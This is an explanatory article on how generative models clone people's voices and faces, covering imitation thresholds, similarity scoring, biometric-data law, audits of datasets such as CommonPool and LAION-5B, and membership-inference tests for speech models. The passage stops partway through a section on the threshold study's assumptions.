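# Voice and face data in AI training sets and the cloning of individuals

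## What it means to clone a person, and what is counted

Voice cloning uses a generative model, a program that produces new audio or images, to make speech in a particular person's voice. Face cloning is the equivalent for pictures and video. The models learn from training sets, which are huge collections of recordings, images and captions. Much of this material is scraped from the public web and contains the voices and faces of real people. For someone who does not want to be cloned, the obvious remedy is to keep their recordings and photos out of these collections. Does that prevent a model from imitating them?

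One direct test suggests that a speech model can imitate a person's voice almost as well without that person's recordings in its training data. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, trained Voicebox, a model that imitates whoever speaks in a short clip, on about 50,000 hours of English speech from some 7,000 people. They then trained a second version from scratch without ten of those people. Given a three-second clip of one of the ten, the first version produced speech that scored 0.708 on average for similarity to the clip, and the second scored 0.687. On the same scale, two real recordings of one speaker average 0.66, and recordings of two different speakers average 0.09. The test covered only ten speakers and one model, but the result fits the way such models work.

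Presence in the training set matters a great deal when a model draws a face from a name alone, but very little when the person's data is given to the model separately. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) studied versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and found that images of people with few pictures in the training set mostly did not resemble them.

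### Three routes to a likeness

One way a person can be cloned is through the training set itself. An image generator learns from captioned pictures, and if enough captions tie a name to a face, typing the name later produces the face. Verma and colleagues use the term "imitation threshold" for the number of training images at which this begins. They found it to be in the hundreds for the faces and models they studied.

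To clone a person by fine-tuning, someone takes a developer's finished model and trains it a little further on a small set of pictures or recordings of that person. Verma and colleagues treat this as separate from their own question and cite DreamBooth and Imagic as methods that aim to produce a likeness from as few examples as possible. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so fine-tuning one doesn't require the developer's permission.

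A user can also supply a recording or photo of a person, called a reference, for the model to imitate at the time of use, without any training on that person. For speech, this is zero-shot cloning, which *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) defines as cloning from a single sample of the speaker's voice, with or without a transcript.

Voicebox can copy a voice it never trained on because it learns by filling gaps. Training blanks out a stretch of a recording, and the model has to reconstruct it from the transcript and the audio on either side. A good reconstruction continues in the same voice, so over thousands of speakers the model learns the general skill of continuing in whatever voice surrounds the gap, without needing speaker labels. When someone uses the model to clone a voice, a reference clip takes the place of the surrounding audio. If the user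 supplies only text, Voicebox speaks in a voice that varies with the random noise from which it starts. Users cannot request a training speaker by name, and each speaker in the training set has contributed far more to the general skill than to any stored copy of their own voice.

Two invented people show how this changes the question of how much data a clone needs. Orla Penhale keeps the accounts of a plumbing firm. There are three photos of her online, one captioned with her name, and her voicemail greeting lasts eleven seconds. Bram Teller has starred in films for twenty years, and there are 40,000 captioned photos of him online.

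Typing "Bram Teller" into an image generator trained on those photos would very probably produce his face, while typing "Orla Penhale" would produce an arbitrary woman. Teller is far over the threshold for this method, and Penhale is nowhere near it. Fine-tuning narrows the gap because only the small set that someone has on hand counts, and a former friend's folder of holiday pictures is enough. Using a reference nearly eliminates the gap, since one photo of Penhale may be enough and her voicemail greeting is longer than the clips that Kim and colleagues used.

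Excluding people from training data mainly protects those who are already famous. If the developer deleted Teller's and Penhale's data from the training set, Teller would gain some protection, because the model should no longer produce his face from his name. Penhale would gain almost nothing, because the model could not draw her by name in the first place and the other cloning methods use data from outside the training set.

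A figure such as "three seconds" or "a few hundred images" means little unless one knows how the clone was made. Three seconds is only the amount of speech needed from the target. In the Voicebox experiment, the model had already been trained on 50,000 hours of speech, nearly all of it from other people.

### How researchers score a likeness

Most studies of cloning report a similarity score computed from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a recognition network computes from a voice or a face. Developers train the network so that embeddings of the same person point in nearly the same direction, while those of different people point in different directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their vector lengths, and ranges from −1 to 1.

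Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. With three, and made-up values, Penhale's case might look like this:

| Recording | Embedding | Similarity to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Reference clip of Penhale | (2, 1, 2) | 1.00 |
| Another real recording of her | (2, 2, 1) | 0.89 |
| Clone made from the reference | (3, 0, 4) | 0.93 |
| A stranger | (1, 2, −2) | 0.00 |

For the second row, the sum is 2×2 + 1×2 + 2×1 = 8. Both lists have length 3, so dividing 8 by 3×3 = 9 gives about 0.89.

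The clone here is closer to the reference than a second genuine recording is, which also happens in practice. Kim and colleagues asked 25 listeners to rate from 1 to 5 how alike two clips sounded, considering speaking style and background noise as well as the voice. For speakers outside the training set, Voicebox's clones averaged 4.47 and real recordings 3.70. A likely reason is that a clone copies one particular clip, including its background noise and mood, whereas people sound different from one recording to the next. A high score therefore means that a clip sounds like the reference, which is slightly different from sounding like the person in general.

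The scores also depend on the network that produced them. A second network might turn Penhale's reference clip into (4, 3) and the stranger's recording into (5, 0), giving a similarity of 20 divided by 25, or 0.80. The stranger's score on this network is therefore close to the 0.89 that Penhale herself received on the first.

The similarity score that counts as a match varies between published studies. *TacoLM* (2024), a paper on a speech model, uses a WavLM network and treats any score above 0.86 as the same speaker. Kim and colleagues used a network from the same family, but more than three quarters of their genuine same-speaker pairs scored below 0.86. Presumably the two teams ran different versions or settings. For faces, Verma and colleagues tested a network called InsightFace on photos of celebrities. Pictures of the same person scored at least 0.56 and pictures of different people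 at most 0.36. The team set its cut-off halfway between, at 0.46, which is far below the one in *TacoLM*.

Rescaling would not solve the problem, because different networks can rank the same clones in different orders. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of how well cloning systems serve queer and transgender speakers, scored the same output with three networks. For a system called ZONOS, one network scored the clones of those speakers significantly higher than those of the comparison group, another scored them significantly lower, and the third found no significant difference. For two other systems, E2TTS and LinaSpeech, all three gave the same result. *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) describes a sensible precaution, scoring every synthetic voice with several networks. However, two of its four networks also supplied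 the embeddings that the tested speech systems took as input, so their scores for those systems might well be inflated.

A network that recognises speakers more accurately is not necessarily better at judging which voices sound alike to people. *VoxSim* (2024), a collection of human ratings of voice similarity, compares two recognition networks. The more accurate one, with an error rate of 0.43% at telling speakers apart, had a correlation of 0.733 with the human ratings. The less accurate one, with an error rate of 0.96%, had a correlation of 0.768. Both correlations are fairly high, but a clone could still fool a network and not a listener, or the reverse. With faces, the wrong network can also distort comparisons between groups. Verma and colleagues dropped a network called FaceNet after it struggled to tell people of certain demographics apart.

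Readers can interpret a similarity score when they also have the scores that the same network gives to real same-person and different-person pairs. For speech, a low similarity to the reference could come from a different voice or from mere noise, so studies usually also report the word error rate, which is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the output.

### Imitation and memorisation

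When Teller types his own name as a prompt, he might get a near copy of a photo that an agency took of him at a premiere, down to the lighting and the tie. This is memorisation, the replication of a specific training item. He might also get a picture of himself on a tractor, though he has never sat on one. This is imitation, which Verma and colleagues define as recognisable output under varying prompts.

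To measure imitation rather than copying, the team wrote five prompts unlike the captions in the training data (one did turn up, three times among 2.3 billion captions) and generated 1,000 pictures per person. They also had to decide how much of a person's varied appearance a model must reproduce. The training pictures of the actor Samuel L. Jackson vary in age, hair and beard, but Stable Diffusion drew a single, easily recognisable version of him, middle-aged and bald with little or no beard. The team therefore compared each person's generated pictures with only the ten training images that resembled them most, because averaging over all the training images would have made a good likeness look poor.

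Memorisation and imitation call for different remedies. Deleting duplicates from a training set is worth doing because, according to earlier work that Verma and colleagues cite, duplicates make both more likely. But a filter that blocks outputs matching a training photo would miss the tractor picture, which matches none. The agency has a complaint about the copy, while Teller's is about the tractor picture. A clone of Penhale made from her voicemail greeting can only be imitation, because she was never in the training set.

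### When a voice or face is biometric data

A photo or recording of a person's face or voice often has no special legal protection, because the strictest rules apply to the data that is computed from it.

Article 4(14) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as "personal data resulting from specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, where the data allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 treats biometric data as special category data when they are processed to identify someone uniquely, and prohibits that processing unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The definition lists facial images, but under Recital 51, part of the regulation's preamble, photographs count only when someone processes them by a technical means that allows identification. PANELFIT's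 guidance page *Biometric data* gives extracting and measuring facial features as an example. According to an official answer in the records of the Oireachtas (2018), Ireland's parliament, the plain JPEG on the country's Public Services Card was not special category data under this rule.

The GDPR's definition of biometric data matters outside the GDPR too. The EU's AI Act defines the term separately, but its definition should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's, according to the European Commission's *Recital 14* page. British law repeats the GDPR's wording. The ICO, the UK regulator, adds in *Key data protection concepts* that information about the dead is not personal information, so a clone of a dead actor falls outside these rules.

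Penhale's photo on the firm's website is thus probably not biometric data when a developer scrapes it. It remains personal data as long as she is identifiable, and she keeps the ordinary rights over it, including a right to erasure in some circumstances. An embedding that a recognition network computes from the photo to identify her fits the definition of biometric data well. The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced in October the member states' negotiating position on amendments, and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data.

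The best-known American statute is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* lists voiceprints and scans of face geometry as biometric identifiers and expressly excludes photographs. According to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026), companies must inform people and obtain their consent before collecting an identifier, and must pay $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

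Courts are now being asked whether training a voice model creates voiceprints. Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* describes nine proposed class actions from May 2026, in which Illinois voice professionals allege that companies derived voiceprints from public recordings to build voice AI. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* reports that the plaintiffs suing Google tie thousands of hours of speech to products such as Gemini Live and YouTube's automatic dubbing. The allegations are unproven. The defendants respond that the plaintiffs have not shown any use of their recordings, and Apple's lawyers object that the complaint alleges only that the recordings are available online. This objection is hard for an outsider to answer, because a clone of a narrator's voice is not evidence that the narrator was in the training set.

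Even when a company has computed something from a face or voice, a claim can depend on whether the result could identify anyone. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) discusses *Zellmer v. Meta*, in which a federal appeals court dismissed a man's BIPA claim because the face scan could not be used to identify him. Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that in June 2026 a judge let voiceprint claims against Meta go forward because that point was still in dispute. References are also being litigated. Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans* covers a proposed class action over photos that users upload to the Grok chatbot for editing.

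Under these definitions, a service that tries to prevent cloning may need the same kind of consent as someone who wants to clone a person. To check uploads against a list of protected people, the service has to compute and keep embeddings that let it recognise them.

### Uses that a control has to spare

Some people want their voice or face cloned. People who expect to lose their speech to motor neurone disease or throat surgery can record themselves beforehand and later speak through a model in their old voice. If they made no recordings, family videos may have to serve as the reference. Actors can dub their own performances into languages they do not speak, narrators can license their voices, and many people want to edit their own portraits. Satirists and documentary makers also use the likenesses of public figures, sometimes without asking them.

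These welcome uses rely on the same techniques as impersonation, so a control that disables a technique blocks both. Consent checks can also exclude legitimate users. A service that asks the owner of a voice to read a sentence aloud would turn away a patient who can no longer speak. Kim and colleagues warn that protecting one voice may also restrict other people who sound like it. If Penhale opts out, a sister with a similar voice may no longer be able to clone her own.

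## What audits of training sets found about voices and faces

Penhale has to know she is in a training set before she can opt out of it. Developers rarely list the people in their data, and the collections are too large for anyone to look through. Most of the available evidence comes from audits, in which outside researchers download and inspect part of a public collection.

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its curators extracted image addresses from 2014 to 2022 snapshots of Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of the web. For captions, they used each image's alt text, the description that web authors attach for people who cannot see the picture. They then downloaded the images, filtered out explicit material and some duplicates, ran a face detector over the rest,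 and released the collection in April 2023.

The auditors did not have space for all 12.8 billion images in CommonPool, so in April 2025 they downloaded the official small version, a random thousandth of the whole, and scaled up what they found. To find documents and names, they used software to search the captions and any text inside the images, then checked the hits by eye. Their totals are minimums because they leave out whatever the software missed. Lack of space also limited *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), a study of how owners of images and websites signal refusal, to CommonPool's two smallest versions, the larger of which has 128 million images.

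### Faces and documents in CommonPool

In a random sample of 100,000 images, the curators' face detector, SCRFD, marked a face in about 25,000, and Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, marked one in about 19,000. At those rates, the detectors would mark a face in 2.4 to 3.2 billion images in the full pool, though some of these would be drawings or false alarms.

CommonPool's download script blurs the faces that the SCRFD detector marked. To estimate how many it missed, Hong and colleagues checked the 1,445 images in which Rekognition detected a face and SCRFD did not. They found real human faces in 854, drawings in 357, and no face in 234. At that rate, the script leaves human faces unblurred in 100 to 119 million images in the full pool. The true figure is probably higher, because the team did not check images in which both detectors found no face, or count images in which SCRFD detected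 one face but missed another.

Most of the missed faces would be of little use for cloning because they took up fewer than 400 square pixels, roughly 20 by 20, although plenty were sharp. Perhaps more important, 52 of the 854 images came with a name, in the caption or in the picture itself. That would mean between six and seven million such images in the full pool. Another 48 of the 854 clearly showed a child under 13.

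The missed faces were also smaller, darker and, by Rekognition's estimate, younger than those SCRFD detected. Face detectors are known to do worse on darker skin, and the auditors suggest that the difference in brightness may reflect this, but they cannot confirm it from their data.

Hong and colleagues searched the small version of the pool for some 48,000 well-known people and found nearly all of the names, in about 113,000 images. Donald Trump appeared more than twice as often as anyone else. At the same rate, the full pool would average about 2,500 images per name, well above the imitation threshold of a few hundred. That average overstates the count for a typical person, because a few people account for a large share of the images and some matches are presumably namesakes.

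The auditors also found credit cards, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. They counted résumés more carefully, starting with a keyword search that returned 3,634 images that could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 showed a legible and apparently genuine résumé. For 168 of the 805, the team found a person online, usually on LinkedIn, who matched at least three details, such as a job title or a university. From this they estimated that the full pool contains 136,000 to 200,000 résumés of identifiable people. Many of the résumés included a photo next to the person's name and contact details.

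### Why the blurring is optional and the copies are permanent

CommonPool is a table of links to images, not a collection of image files. Each row has an image's web address, its caption and some technical data, including the position of every face that SCRFD found. To get the images, users run a script that downloads each one from its original website. Blurring can only happen at that point, on the user's own computer, and the user can skip it. The face positions also make it easier to extract the faces.

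The option to switch off the blurring matters more than the detector's errors. The detector missed about 100 million faces, a small fraction of the total, while the other two or three billion images depend on whoever downloads them leaving the blurring on. The curators found that blurring made little difference to the performance of models trained on the pool, but the models they tested match pictures with text. Someone training a model to draw portraits would have an obvious reason to switch the blurring off.

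Distributing links also means that nobody can recall the images, because each person who runs the script makes a new copy and no one keeps a register of the copies. According to Hong and colleagues, users had downloaded the DataComp collections 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. If Penhale's firm takes her photo off its website, the script will return an error message instead of the photo, but people who ran it earlier will still have their copies.

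By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in the small version no longer worked, although all of them had worked when the curators built the pool two years earlier. In 19% of those failures, the website's server had refused access. Some of these images still opened in an ordinary browser, so the sites were probably blocking the download script specifically. The blocking did not affect copies that people had already made. The script also ignores robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers may fetch from a website, though it does honor opt-outs attached to individual images.

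Deleting the original image may not stop new downloads, because copies spread to other websites. Of the 168 verified résumés, 107 came from image servers belonging to Bing and Pinterest. The auditors traced one military document with a social security number to a social media account in the person's own name, but CommonPool's link pointed to a copy on a different site.

CommonPool's predecessor, LAION-5B, has the same design and overlaps heavily with it. It is a table of about five billion links and captions, which the non-profit LAION drew from Common Crawl and released in 2022. The developers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen have disclosed training on parts of it. When someone found their medical records through LAION-5B and asked for their removal, one of its creators replied that this was up to the website hosting the images. LAION withdrew the collection in December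 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Neither step affected the copies other people had already downloaded or the models developers had already trained.

It is unclear whether any commercial model has trained on CommonPool. The curators meant it for academic research, but the table's licence permits commercial use, and some people who reported problems with the script said they were downloading the pool for a company.

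### Where the speech comes from

Much more is known about where speech recordings come from than about who is in them. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), an audit of publicly documented datasets, found that 69% of their speech data and 71% of their video data comes from YouTube. YouTube's terms forbid outsiders from crawling the site, even to collect videos whose owners chose a permissive licence. They also give Google a licence to use uploads for purposes connected with YouTube's business, which may include building machine learning models.

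Voices end up in training data in different ways, as three large corpora show. LibriLight has about 60,000 hours of English audiobooks, read by more than 7,000 volunteers for the LibriVox project. Emilia has about 100,000 hours in six languages, from online videos and podcasts. YODAS has more than 500,000 hours in over 100 languages, all from YouTube. Neither Emilia nor YODAS identifies its speakers by name, so it is hard to tell how many people they include.

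LibriVox's readers agreed to put their recordings in the public domain, which allows any use, though many did so years before anyone could clone a voice from a short clip. For the other two corpora, permission comes at most from whoever uploaded the recording. A Creative Commons licence, under which a copyright owner lets anyone reuse a work, is an agreement about copyright. If Penhale appears as a guest on a plumbing podcast and the host publishes the episode under such a licence, only the host has given permission.

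Newer and more careful collections have the same gap. *LAION-Audio-XL* (2026) describes a collection of general audio that comes mostly from YouTube and uses only videos under Creative Commons licences. *The People's Speech* (2021) avoided YouTube because of its terms and relied on the Internet Archive, where it found 52,500 hours of transcribed audio under licences that allow commercial use. That answers the objection about YouTube's terms, but the speakers may still not be the people who granted the licence.

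*Augmented Datasheets for Speech Datasets and Ethical Decision-Making* (2023) proposes that makers of speech datasets state whether speakers knew about the collection, whether they consented, and whether they can later withdraw. Withdrawal would be difficult for many existing collections. *Audio-Language Datasets of Scenes and Events* (2024), a survey, notes that makers of YouTube-based audio datasets cannot share the audio itself, so they typically publish links and timestamps with a download script. Copies of the recordings therefore spread the same way CommonPool's images do.

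Developers differ in how much they disclose. *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data of three widely used open-weight speech models. F5-TTS trained on Emilia, and XTTS-v2 trained on LibriLight, another public audiobook corpus and some internal recordings. CosyVoice2's data is described only as "large-scale in-house data". Someone worried that their voice was used could in principle search all of F5-TTS's training data, some of XTTS-v2's and none of CosyVoice2's. Commercial developers of image, speech and video models often disclose nothing specific, and the YouTube percentages above don't cover their private collections.

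### How people can find out whether they are included

LAION-5B's creators pointed people to CLIP retrieval, a search tool that finds images in the collection that match a typed description. Its public website has since closed, although anyone with the skill can still run the code. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool, works with Spawning AI, a company whose tool lets people search for their own data and ask for its removal.

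Such tools help only people who already suspect they are in a collection. A search for Penhale's name would find the one photo captioned with it and miss the other two. Searching by face or voice would work better, but someone would have to compute an embedding of everyone in the collection, which raises the biometric consent problem again. Hong and colleagues point out that a search tool is just as useful to a stranger gathering information about someone.

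When the training set is secret, auditors can only test the model itself. They can use membership inference to guess from the model's output whether a particular item was in its training data. The method relies on the fact that models tend to reproduce items they trained on slightly more faithfully than other items.

Cai and colleagues developed such a test for speech models fine-tuned on a private set of voices. The auditor gives the model a real recording of a person as the reference and has it speak the same words. Any modern speech model will imitate the voice, but one trained on that person's voice should do so more closely. The auditor repeats this with several recordings, joins the outputs, and computes the similarity score between the real and generated speech. A score above some cut-off suggests that the person was in the fine-tuning set.

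To test how well this works, the team fine-tuned F5-TTS, XTTS-v2 and CosyVoice2 so that they would know which speakers had been used in the fine-tuning. They drew 50 speakers for the test from each of two collections of read English speech, VCTK and British Dialect, then trained on some of them and held back the rest.

The main measure of accuracy is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen speaker from the training set scores higher than a randomly chosen speaker from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With three recordings per person, the AUC ranged from 0.841, for XTTS-v2 on VCTK, to nearly 1, and was 0.980 for CosyVoice2 on VCTK. When the cut-off was set to wrongly flag only 1% of speakers outside the training set, the test identified 85% of the speakers CosyVoice2 had trained on. It identified about 47% with a single recording per person and about 95% with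 seven to nine.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether a specific recording was in the fine-tuning set, which is harder. The test compares the timing and fine acoustic detail of the real and generated clips, and the auditor must know which public model the developer started from. Its AUC was between 0.80 and 0.90. For CosyVoice2 on VCTK, it identified 28% of the training recordings at a 1% false alarm rate. It still worked when all the recordings came from speakers in the fine-tuning set, so it must pick up traces of individual recordings as well as of voices.

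These results are impressive, but they probably don't carry over to the question most people would ask, which is whether their podcast was among the 100,000 hours that a model first trained on. Cai and colleagues tested only fine-tuning. With VCTK, they used 5,000 recordings from fewer than 50 people, an average of more than 100 each, which should affect the model strongly. Each person's share of a large corpus is tiny. Leaving ten speakers out of Voicebox's training set barely lowered the similarity of their clones, so a test for one person's recordings would have very little to detect.

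Even with a 1% false alarm rate, many positive results can be wrong if few of the people tested were in the training data. Suppose 1,000 narrators test a model that a company fine-tuned on the voices of ten of them. At the rates for CosyVoice2, the test would correctly flag eight or nine of the ten and wrongly flag about ten of the other 990, so a narrator with a positive result would have slightly less than an even chance of having been in the data. To choose the cut-off for a positive result, the auditor needs recordings of people who were definitely not in the data. A service that blocks uploads of other people's voices may also block the audit.

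A negative result doesn't prove much either, because developers can train with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example has much influence on the model. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, this reduced both versions of the test to near guesswork, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.54. They warn that differential privacy typically makes the generated speech worse, so developers may not want to use it.

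The evidence for images is sometimes much stronger. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers entered captions from the training data into several models and got back over a thousand pictures almost identical to the originals. If a model produced a near copy of Teller's premiere photo, that would be hard to explain unless the photo was in its training data. But this method only works for pictures the model has memorised, and it probably hasn't memorised most people's photos.

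### Lawsuits and regulators

The Illinois voice professionals who sued nine companies in May 2026 face a central problem in proving that their voices were in the training data. The defendants are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. According to The American Bazaar, the cases were before seven federal judges in August, and Apple had asked for one judge to hear them all. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that Google and Meta had asked the judges to dismiss the claims against them. The allegations were still unproven when Yelovets described the cases on 20 October. The complaints also rely on laws about publicity rights, consumer protection and unjust enrichment, so they might survive in part even if the companies never made anything that counts as a voiceprint.

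If the cases go ahead, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' records of their training data, which would be far better evidence than any test of a model's output. Yelovets expects the litigation to draw attention to these records and whether a company can show how a voice entered its systems and what happened to it afterwards.

Jason Isbell and several other musicians make a similar complaint in a proposed class action in a Massachusetts federal court, accusing the music generator Suno of extracting and exploiting their identifying attributes (Law360, *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*).

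Two other voice cases have survived early challenges, though neither is clearly about training data. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a California judge let the former radio host David Greene continue his suit against Google over a voice in its NotebookLM product. Google had argued in a demurrer that the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true, so the ruling does not establish whose voice it is. The Illinois voiceprint claims against Meta that survived in June concern recordings of people using its Messenger app, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026).

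The clearest regulatory precedent is Clearview AI, a company that scraped photos from social media to build a face search engine. Regulators in several countries found this unlawful, and fines ran to millions of dollars. European authorities applied the GDPR even though the company is based in the United States. The precedent fits image generators imperfectly, because Clearview's product identifies people rather than generating pictures of them. Hong and colleagues argue that the GDPR could still apply to anyone who trains a model on CommonPool and offers it to people in the EU, because photos that are public online remain personal data there. California's privacy law exempts much "publicly available information", and a company could argue that this includes a staff photo like Penhale's.

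## How many training images a model needs before it can draw someone by name

If only a few captioned pictures in an image generator's training set show a person, typing that person's name usually produces a stranger's face. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many pictures a model needs before it produces the right face. The paper is the published version of the 2024 study discussed above, and several numbers have changed. All the models tested date from 2022 or earlier, so the results describe an older generation of image generators.

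Earlier research focused on memorisation. As Verma and colleagues recount, teams led by Gowthami Somepalli and Nicholas Carlini showed in 2023 that image generators can reproduce pictures from their training data, especially duplicated ones. Neither team asked how many pictures of one person a model needs to draw that person in a new scene.

### The ideal experiment and its substitute

The direct way to find the threshold for one person would be to train separate models on versions of a training set that differ only in how many pictures of that person they include, then look for the smallest number that produces a recognisable face. If more pictures never make the likeness worse, a developer could halve the remaining range with each model, so the search would take about 17 models for a person with 100,000 pictures. One training run of Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000, so the whole search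 would cost roughly $10 million.

Verma and colleagues compared different people within a finished model instead. Stable Diffusion's training set includes some people with ten pictures, some with 300 and some with 50,000. If the model can draw most people who have more than 300 pictures and few people who have fewer, 300 is a reasonable estimate of how many pictures anyone would need. The estimate applies to a group, not to a particular person. The team made one for celebrities and one for politicians, with 400 people in each group.

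### Counting a person's pictures

To count someone's pictures, the team searched the captions in LAION's collections for the name. But on average, only about 60% of the images with a matching caption showed what the caption named. For example, some pictures captioned with the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, don't show her. The team therefore collected five to ten photos of each person from Google, checked them by hand, and kept only the training images with a matching face. The checking was necessary because every photo the software picked out for Miguel Bezos showed Jeff Bezos.

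The counts are probably too low, because about a quarter of the image links no longer worked. If the lost images were as likely to show the person as the surviving ones, most of the true counts would be about a third higher, and so would the thresholds.

The method also ignores pictures that show a person without naming them in the caption. To see how much this matters, the team ran face recognition on 100,000 random LAION images, looking for ten very famous people. It matched Abraham Lincoln 52 times, and only one of those captions mentioned him. The team considers the omission negligible because the other 51 images are just 0.051% of the sample, but the same share of 2.3 billion images is about 1.2 million, far more than the 70,722 the study counts for Lincoln. Some of the matches may be mistakes, since 52 is surprisingly high. Even if they are correct, the omission may not matter much,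 because a picture without a name can't do much to teach a model which face belongs to the name.

### Where the likeness appears

For each person, the team averaged the similarity scores between 1,000 generated pictures and the ten closest training images. People with few training images averaged close to 0, and the most photographed celebrities about 0.5. The team then sorted everyone by number of training images and used a standard algorithm, PELT, to find where the scores jump.

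A small example with made-up numbers shows how this works:

| Training images | 20 | 90 | 180 | 310 | 420 | 700 | 1,500 | 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

The algorithm splits the row in two, takes the mean of each part, and adds up the squared distances between the scores and their means. The best split is between 310 and 420 images, which gives means of 0.04 and 0.25 and a total of 0.0076. Moving the split one place to the left raises the total to 0.0208, and one place to the right raises it to 0.0323. A fixed penalty for each split stops the algorithm from cutting the row into tiny pieces.

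The algorithm can also return a split when the scores rise steadily, so a threshold of 400 does not prove that the scores jump at 400.

The two versions of the study give these thresholds:

| Model | Images in training set | Celebrities, 2024 | Celebrities, 2025 | Politicians, 2024 | Politicians, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 399 | 234 | 284 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 364 | 371 | 234 | 302 |
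| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 527 | 617 | 369 | 385 |
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | not tested | 626 | not tested | 449 |

According to the 2024 figures, a model needed 364 pictures of a celebrity in a training set of 2.3 billion, or about one in 6.3 million, to be able to draw them by name.

The number of pictures of a person seems to matter more than their share of the training data. The celebrity thresholds for the latent diffusion model and Stable Diffusion 2.1 are almost equal, although Stable Diffusion 2.1 had nearly 15 times as much training data. This is weak evidence, because the models also differ in other ways. The team suspects that version 2.1 has a higher threshold than the 1.x versions because of its text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers. Versions 1.1 to 1.5 all use the same encoder, and in the 2024 analysis their thresholds for politicians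 were all 234 or 252 images.

The published paper reports the celebrity threshold for Stable Diffusion 1.1 as 399 ± 3 in one place and 399 ± 85 in another. The team repeated the calculation 1,000 times on random subsets of the celebrities. The larger margin is probably the spread of those 1,000 results and the smaller one the uncertainty in their average, since 85 divided by the square root of 1,000 is about 2.7. Repeating the calculation more often would shrink the smaller margin. The larger one is the useful one because the threshold could easily have been 320 or 480 with a different set of celebrities.

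Reaching the threshold doesn't guarantee a good likeness. For one version of Stable Diffusion, politicians above the threshold averaged a similarity of 0.26, below the team's cut-off of 0.46 for treating two photos as the same person. That average could come from a faint resemblance in every picture or a good one in some of them. The likeness also keeps improving with more training pictures. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 2024 analysis found a second jump at 4,688 pictures for politicians and 8,571 for celebrities. Teller, with 40,000 captioned photos, is past both, but generated pictures of him still might not score as high as a genuine photo.

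### People the threshold gets wrong

To check the scores against human judgement, the team asked 15 people to rate 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities from 1 to 5 on how closely they resembled real photos. The raters did not know the purpose of the study. Half of the celebrities had fewer training images than the threshold and half had more. The ratings put the celebrities in nearly the same order as the similarity scores, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

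The team then counted a rating of 3 or more as a successful likeness and compared the results with the threshold's predictions. The predictions were correct for 33 of the 40 celebrities (82.5%), where guessing would get about 20 right. That is good for a rule based only on the number of images. However, many of the 40 were probably easy cases, with either a handful of pictures or many thousands, so the rule may be less accurate for people near the threshold.

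The team found only 172 training images of the actor Thandiwe Newton under that spelling, well below the threshold, yet her generated pictures scored 0.26, while celebrities with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. Captions also spell her name Thandie, and the team found another 12,177 images under that spelling. The text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same representation, so pictures captioned with one help the model to draw the other. Most of the other celebrities whose faces appeared despite a low count also had a second name.

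A developer who tried to remove Thandiwe Newton from the training set by deleting all 172 search results for "Thandiwe Newton" would miss 99% of her pictures.

The model drew other people poorly even though it had many training images of them. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 images but is alone in only six. When a caption names one person and the picture shows four, the model has little information to match the name to the right face. The same problem may explain why celebrities have higher thresholds than politicians. Among people with fewer than 1,000 images, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities. But group photos account for only about 20% of the people who scored badly despite having many images, and the team found no common cause for the rest.

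### Three assumptions behind the number

The method only works if people with similar image counts are interchangeable, if nothing else correlated with the count affects the likeness, and if every picture of a person contributes equally. Verma and colleagues tested all three assumptions and concluded that they hold, but the tests are weaker than that conclusion suggests.

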